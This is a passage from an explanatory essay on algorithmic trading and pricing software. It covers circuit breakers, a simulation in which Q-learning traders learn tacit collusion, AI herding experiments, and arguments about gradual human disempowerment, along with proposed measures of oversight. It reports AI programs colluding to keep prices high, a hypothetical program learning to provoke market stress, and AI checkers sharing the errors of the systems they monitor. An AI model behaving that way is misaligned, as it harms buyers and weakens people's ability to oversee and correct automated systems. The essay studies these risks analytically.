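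Market-wide circuit breakers avoid this problem by halting all US shares at once. Under current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, again at 13 percent, and for the rest of the day at 20 percent. The index reached the first level on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. On two of them, 12 and 16 March, it fell further after the halt and ended the day down about 9.5 and 12 percent.

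Those further falls don't show that the halts failed. Investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less, so prices could keep falling even if a pause had interrupted a feedback loop. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market. But the exchanges were judging their own rules, and nobody can observe how the market would have moved on those days without the halts.

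Exchanges can also cancel completed trades. After the flash crash, they cancelled trades at prices 60 percent or more away from the 2:40 p.m. price and let the others stand. This protected people whose automatic sell orders had gone through at absurd prices, but it could penalize the buyers the market had needed.

Suppose a share was trading at $40 before the crash, and a trading firm bought it for $15 during the crash and sold it for $30 a minute later. The exchange cancels the purchase because it was 62.5 percent below the earlier price, but lets the sale stand because it was only 25 percent below. The firm must then deliver a share it doesn't own, and loses $10 if it buys one at $40. A firm that expects this may decide not to buy in the next crash, so the rule for cancelling trades affects how far prices fall before any trade is cancelled.

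### Programs that learn to trade less

Circuit breakers respond to sudden price moves, so they would not detect programs that keep prices slightly wrong every day. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) shows that programs can do this in a simulated financial market.

In the model, two speculators know an asset's true value and try to profit before the price reflects it. Each purchase pushes the price towards that value and leaves less profit for the next. Suppose an asset that normally costs $100 is worth $112 this time, and each unit the speculators buy raises the price by $1.

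| What the speculators do | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| Each buys 4 units, the competitive amount | $108 | $16 |
| Each buys 3 units, as a cartel would | $106 | $18 |
| One buys 4.5 units and the other 3 | $107.50 | $20.25 and $13.50 |

As in the duopoly, each speculator gains by competing while the other holds back. But here a speculator sees only the price, not its rival's orders. The market also includes what Dou and colleagues call noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's true value. If noise traders happen to buy 2 units while both speculators hold back, the price is $108, the same as it would be if both had competed.

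Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs. Each program bases its order on the previous price and the asset's previous and current true values. Its table has 46,500 cells, one for each combination of 31 prices, 10 previous values, 10 current values and 15 orders. A market maker learns from past data how to set the price, balancing accuracy against the cost of holding assets. Other investors respond to the price but ignore news about the asset's current value. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each version of the market.

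The programs earned more than competitive profits across a wide range of conditions, but for two different reasons. When there was little noise and many investors ignored the news, prices revealed how aggressively the speculators had traded. The programs then held back unless the previous price had moved a lot, in which case they traded aggressively. This is tacit collusion with aggressive trading as the punishment, similar to what Calvano and colleagues found in pricing simulations. With little noise, the average profit gain was about 0.75 and profits were about 10 percent above the competitive level. In the example, a profit gain of 0.75 would raise each speculator's profit from $16 to $17.50, or by 9 percent.

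Dou and colleagues explain how trading programs with no understanding of their rivals come to hold back. Early on, rivals trade mostly at random, and aggressive orders earn the most. As both programs start to trade aggressively, those orders earn less. Through occasional experiments, the programs then learn that holding back earns more after a moderate price change. Once both hold back, price changes stay moderate, so both continue to hold back.

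With a lot of noise, the programs can't tell from prices who did what, and punishment stops working. They still held back, but because of an error in how they learned. In the example, if noise traders buy or sell 20 units, the price moves by $20. A speculator who bought 4 units gains or loses an extra $80, while one who bought 3 gains or loses $60. After a large loss, the program lowers its estimate for the bigger order and may never try it again, so the estimate can stay too low. After a lucky gain, it repeats the order until later results correct the estimate. The programs therefore end up avoiding large orders that would have been profitable.

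Dou and colleagues call the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". More noise reduces profits on the first route and raises them on the second, so profits are highest when there is either very little noise or a great deal. The second route is close to what Calvano and colleagues call spurious collusion, but both routes affect the market in similar ways. Prices carry less information about what assets are worth, and other people's orders move prices more.

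The finance writer Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word collusion. He argues that colluding means having a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper itself states that there was no agreement or intent. His objection fits the second route well, since each program is simply passing up profit, but it fits the first less well because the programs there punish each other's aggressive trading.

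A more serious problem is how long this could take in a real market. The sessions took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round a second, around the clock, that would take between about eight months and 1,600 years. At a thousand rounds a second, it would take between 6 hours and 19 months. But the programs also learn the asset's true value at the end of each round, and companies' true values rarely become known that quickly.

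Dou and colleagues answer that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets before using them. This would save time, but Calvano and colleagues found that such training may not carry over fully to new rivals. Dou and colleagues also mention that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning. The approval shows that the technique is in use, but it isn't evidence that any traders' programs have learned to hold back together.

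### Will AI traders move together?

Central banks have paid more attention to the opposite danger, that programs will trade too much in the same direction. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. It also said that a trading program could learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. The Bank presented both as possibilities, not as findings about programs already in use.

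The experimental evidence is mixed. In 2025 Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve, repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information than people did and followed other traders less. But when their instructions explicitly told them to maximize profit, they could be led to follow the crowd in situations where following was the better choice.

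Such experiments test whether a program copies other traders' decisions, but the funds in August 2007 may not have copied anyone. According to Khandani and Lo, they had reached similar positions separately, and then had to sell because their losses left them with too little capital. Programs that don't copy other traders would offer little protection against such forced selling unless they also chose different shares or borrowed less.

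## Does an unplanned outcome mean lost human control?

Nobody at the hedge funds planned the wave of forced selling in August 2007, and neither bookseller planned to charge $23 million for a book about flies. Both episodes soon ended, and people still ran the firms afterwards. The gradual disempowerment argument concerns a slower change, in which people lose influence over the economy through many small decisions that are each sensible for the firm making them.

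### How delegation could weaken people's influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies and states have served people. The first is that people control them deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. The second is that economies and states have needed human work, judgment and spending to function. Firms pay wages because they need workers, and they make what people want because people spend those wages.

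Software that does a job better or more cheaply weakens this dependence. A firm that delegates the job saves money and may take customers from firms that refuse. If most firms delegate, then even if none of them intends it, less income reaches workers, fewer employees can object to a decision, and firms have less reason to serve customers who live on wages.

Suppose a landowner can build either apartments or a data centre. People who work nearby can pay $120,000 a year in rent for the apartments, and an AI company offers $100,000 for the data centre, so the landowner builds apartments. If software takes over some of the tenants' work and they can pay only $80,000, the landowner builds the data centre. The landowner's goal hasn't changed, and nobody has decided that housing matters less.

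*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes researchers who claim that social systems have stayed aligned with human interests "only because of the necessity of human participation". The word "only" makes this a strong claim, since laws and customs also restrain firms. The researchers expect those restraints to weaken too, because they think losses of human influence in the economy, politics and culture would reinforce one another.

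The evidence on pricing software tests only a small part of this argument. The software replaces the judgment of people who set prices, but the buyers in the field studies were still people (drivers, renters and shoppers) who could buy less when prices rose. None of those studies examined whether software had reduced wages or people's share of total spending.

### Processes that outlast their participants

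*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to run their course no matter who carries out each step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member to stay away.

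In his main story, companies adopt software to manage their staff because companies without it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, too fast for regulators to follow, and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. In other versions, software replaces engineers before managers, or banks automate instead of losing their business. All versions end the same way because competition replaces slower production with faster production, whichever company supplies it.

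These stories illustrate the idea but are not evidence for it, since Critch wrote every ending. They also do not fully explain why shareholders would let companies pursue production instead of profit, when they would have a strong reason to stop them. In Critch's story, board members are worried but can no longer tell whether their companies serve people.

Either firm in the duopoly can bring the high price down alone, just as one bookseller ended the fly book spiral, so the price is not robust in Critch's sense. The owners who told their managers to chase sales fit his description better, because none of them gains by stopping alone and anyone who bought one of their firms would face the same choice. The events of August 2007 also fit it better, because any fund that had borrowed heavily to hold the same shares would have come under pressure to sell.

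Critch recommends giving every AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside and reducing the competitive pressure itself. He also thinks some of these processes are good for people, such as a market in which firms compete to find better ways of regulating AI.

### Collusion and instability among AI agents

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) define collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Under this definition, programs can collude without any developer intending it, because they may learn that it is profitable. Hammond and colleagues write that the figures from German gas stations "strongly suggest" that the algorithms there adapted to collude. The data don't support that strong a claim, because margins alone can't show why prices rose.

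Their account of instability is more relevant to foresight. They treat a group of learning programs as a system in which each program's strategy changes in response to the others. A single Q-learning program will find the best strategy under modest conditions, but several together may cycle through strategies without settling. In mathematical models, chaos becomes more common as the number of learning programs grows. A small change in how often programs experiment can also abruptly change which outcomes are stable.

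Hammond and colleagues knew of no such chaos in leading AI systems when they wrote. If it occurred in a market, each firm would still choose its goal and an authority could still halt trading, but neither could reliably predict what changing the settings would do.

### Markets never had a planner

Ferguson and Hayek described unplanned outcomes long before pricing software existed, so an unplanned outcome doesn't prove that software has taken control away from anyone. Kulveit and colleagues can accept this, because their argument is about what markets depend on, not whether anyone plans them. In Hayek's example, the price of tin reflects what people want and know. It would do so less well if people's wages came to pay for only a small share of what the economy produces.

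In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson doubts that people would lose their economic influence even then. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. If they do earn wages, competition among them may push wages down to their running costs, and governments could tax anything above that. In the data centre example, the former tenants are worse off, but the $100,000 a year still goes to a person, the landowner.

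Kulveit replied that property and taxes both depend on the state. People who live on investments or state payments need the state to keep protecting them, whereas people who work can earn more if they lose their savings. This reply shows that people would depend more on the state, but not that the state would fail them.

### Owners who gain from high prices

If a firm's program learns to keep prices high without being told to, and the owner sees the profits and leaves it alone, the owner may intend the high prices even though nobody wrote that intention down. Davidson makes a similar point about the economy as a whole. He thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either involve AI that does not do what people want or leave power in the hands of a few people. He guesses that everyone losing power even though AI systems do what people want is a tenth as likely as a catastrophe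 from misbehaving AI or an extreme concentration of power.

But high profits don't prove that an owner knows why prices are high. The owners in the duopoly with faulty demand estimates would see only good results in their accounts. Owners can also end up worse off because of the goals they set, as happened to those who rewarded sales.

An authority could tell the cases apart by informing the owner of what the program is doing. An owner who then keeps the program unchanged has accepted the high price, whatever the original instructions were. People still control the price in that case, but they are the ones who gain from it. The buyers never controlled it and relied on competition to protect them.

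Kulveit answers the claim that owners stay in charge by pointing to Britain's tax authority, which still collects money in the king's name although the king has little say over how much it collects or how the government spends it. An owner's control over automated companies could become similarly nominal. Another participant in the discussion objected that English kings did not lose their power unnoticed. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later kings gave way peacefully partly because they knew this. If owners resisted as hard, the loss of control would be neither quiet nor gradual.

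### Vendors and platforms

In some markets, one company can control the aggregate outcome even though no individual advertiser or landlord can. Google could raise average ad prices by changing its auction settings, and RealPage could change its recommendations to all its customers at once.

The best reply draws on an idea that Critch developed with help from Thomas Krendl Gilbert. Gilbert explains that one should look at roles and market structure, such as whether there is a monopoly, rather than at what particular firms do. If RealPage gave up a feature that raised rents, landlords might switch to a vendor that still offered it. RealPage could then choose what its own product does but would have little influence over rents.

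How well this reply works depends on how easily customers can switch vendors. RealPage said it had no true competitors, so another vendor could not have replaced it quickly. A rule that binds every vendor would also remove the reason to switch. Restricting what a common vendor may do with competitors' data may therefore be the remedy whether we look at roles or at RealPage.

A company can also affect prices without controlling them. Hammond and colleagues warn that a few AI models could make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents. An update to one model could move prices in many markets at once, and its developer might not know that firms use the model for pricing.

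### Can governments step in?

Public authorities can change the rules for every firm, and Davidson expects them to have time to do so. Gradual problems become easier to understand as they develop, and only a few countries and companies lead in AI, which should make agreements between them easier. He therefore doubts that researchers need to work on the problem far in advance.

Authorities also have tools other than lawsuits. Besides forced pauses like the circuit breakers on stock exchanges, Hammond and colleagues suggest making programs return to earlier strategies when a market leaves its normal range, limiting how often they may update, or staggering their updates. They also cite Cartea and colleagues (2022), who found that larger steps between permitted prices can obstruct collusion.

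Kulveit and colleagues doubt that states will keep using such powers for their citizens' benefit, because a state that no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to look after them. Governments also compete with one another. In one version of Critch's story, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and boom, and stricter countries either relax their own rules or fall behind. One of Kulveit's co-authors added that even leaders who want to cooperate may fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

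Critch's companies also escape antitrust law because they sell cheap goods, which makes it hard to show that they have harmed consumers. In most of the pricing cases, the alleged harm is a high price, so that obstacle is absent. The gap in the law is instead that tacit collusion between independent programs is legal, and lawmakers have to decide whether to change that.

Two works from 2026 address how well governments would respond. The forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that Kulveit and colleagues assume today's institutions are aligned enough with people's interests to correct their own mistakes. If that assumption is too optimistic, remedies that rely on those institutions may also fail. The post also summarizes a paper by Subramanyam Sahoo, in which people delegate more to AI because it is more efficient, lose their own skills as a result, and find it increasingly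 hard to resist. An agency that uses software to check pricing software could face this problem if none of its staff can still do the analysis themselves.

So far, US authorities have required RealPage to change its software and exchanges have added trading pauses, so people can still correct these markets. These cases can't show whether Kulveit and colleagues' fears are justified, because the governments involved still depend on working people for taxes and votes.

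### Prices that nobody reviews

Measurements could settle some of these disagreements. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major decisions that AI systems make and the amount of money they spend without supervision. In a pricing market, the equivalent measure is the share of price changes that no person reviews, which would show how far firms have given up choosing individual prices.

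Counting unreviewed decisions could exaggerate the loss of human control. Suppose a shop changes 1,000 prices a week and its staff review only 50 of them, so 95 percent go unreviewed. If the 50 reviewed products bring in 60 percent of the shop's revenue, only 40 percent of revenue comes from unreviewed prices. Staff may also have set a minimum and maximum price for every product, which limits the damage from prices they never review.

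The measure can also make control look stronger than it is. The hotels would count as fully supervised because their managers reviewed every price they changed, but the managers relied on recommendations that the software may have exaggerated.

### Overrides and what follows them

The override rate is the share of recommended prices that people reject. A rate near zero could mean that the software gives good advice or that staff accept whatever it recommends. The 90 percent acceptance rate alleged in the hotel lawsuits is hard to interpret for the same reason.

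A firm could find out which explanation is right by planting errors. Suppose it adds 40 obviously wrong recommendations to 1,960 sound ones. Attentive staff reject 36 of the wrong ones and passive staff reject 2, and both groups accept all the sound ones. Their override rates, 1.8 and 0.1 percent, are both close to zero, but the attentive staff catch 90 percent of the errors and the passive staff 5 percent. The test shows only whether staff notice obvious errors, and they might still miss a price that is slightly too high every day.

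What happens after an override matters as much as the override rate. If the program restores its own price the next night, or a supervisor asks the manager for an explanation, the manager has less control than the rate implies. Even a long-lasting override can mislead, because a manager who regularly replaces the recommended rent with a higher one is clearly in control of the price but does nothing for renters.

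Firms may also use one AI system to check another. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that similar systems can fail in the same way at the same time, and that a person watching them would see only agreement. If the checking program makes the same error about demand as the pricing program, it will approve the resulting high price, and the low override rate will look like a sign of quality.

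### What one firm's new goal does to the market

Researchers could also test whether a change in one firm's goal moves the market price. Suppose firm 1's owner in the duopoly tells its program to maximize profit plus 0.2 for every unit it sells. The program will then charge 0.1 less than before, whatever price firm 2 sets.

| Whose goal changes | How firm 2 sets its price | Both prices before | Firm 1's price after | Firm 2's price after |
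|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's | Best reply | 0.667 | 0.560 | 0.640 |
| Both firms' | Best reply | 0.667 | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| Firm 1's | Matches firm 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the first row, the average price falls by 10 percent, so firm 1's owner has some influence over the market. The test costs firm 1 about 4 percent of its profit. The average also falls by 10 percent in the last row, where both firms start at the price a cartel would choose. The measure therefore shows how much influence one owner has, but not whether prices are competitive.

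A weak effect doesn't prove that people have lost control either. In a market with hundreds of sellers, one firm's goal would hardly matter even if people set every price by hand. So it would help to change all the firms' goals together, as in the second row, where the price falls by 20 percent. If the market price barely moved even then, the process would be robust in Critch's sense. An authority would probably have to order this test, because competitors who agreed among themselves to change their pricing goals could break antitrust law.

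### How long correction takes

How long an authority takes to notice and correct an outcome would show whether its legal power is useful in practice. US exchanges introduced trading pauses for individual shares the month after the flash crash, but in the RealPage case about 21 months passed between the federal lawsuit and the report that the judge had approved the settlement. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate an added cost to tenants of $25 a month for 2019. At that rate, a 21-month delay would cost a tenant about $525.

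An unplanned outcome can take longer to notice than to correct. If Calder-Wang and Kim are right that RealPage's users were already setting rents for joint profit in 2009, some 15 years passed before the federal government sued. Economists needed years of data on rents and occupancy to detect the pattern, whereas anyone watching share prices could see the flash crash.

The date of a settlement is a poor end point for this measure, because rents may stay high after RealPage has changed its software. Measuring until prices return to the competitive level would be better, but that level is hard to estimate. A correction can also cause new problems, which the length of the delay doesn't measure. In August 2015, for example, trading pauses in individual securities contributed to the mispricing of exchange-traded funds.

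Averages of such delays would also leave out every case an authority never noticed. So a country that pursues only blatant cartels could appear to react faster than one that also finds programs keeping prices high in less obvious ways.
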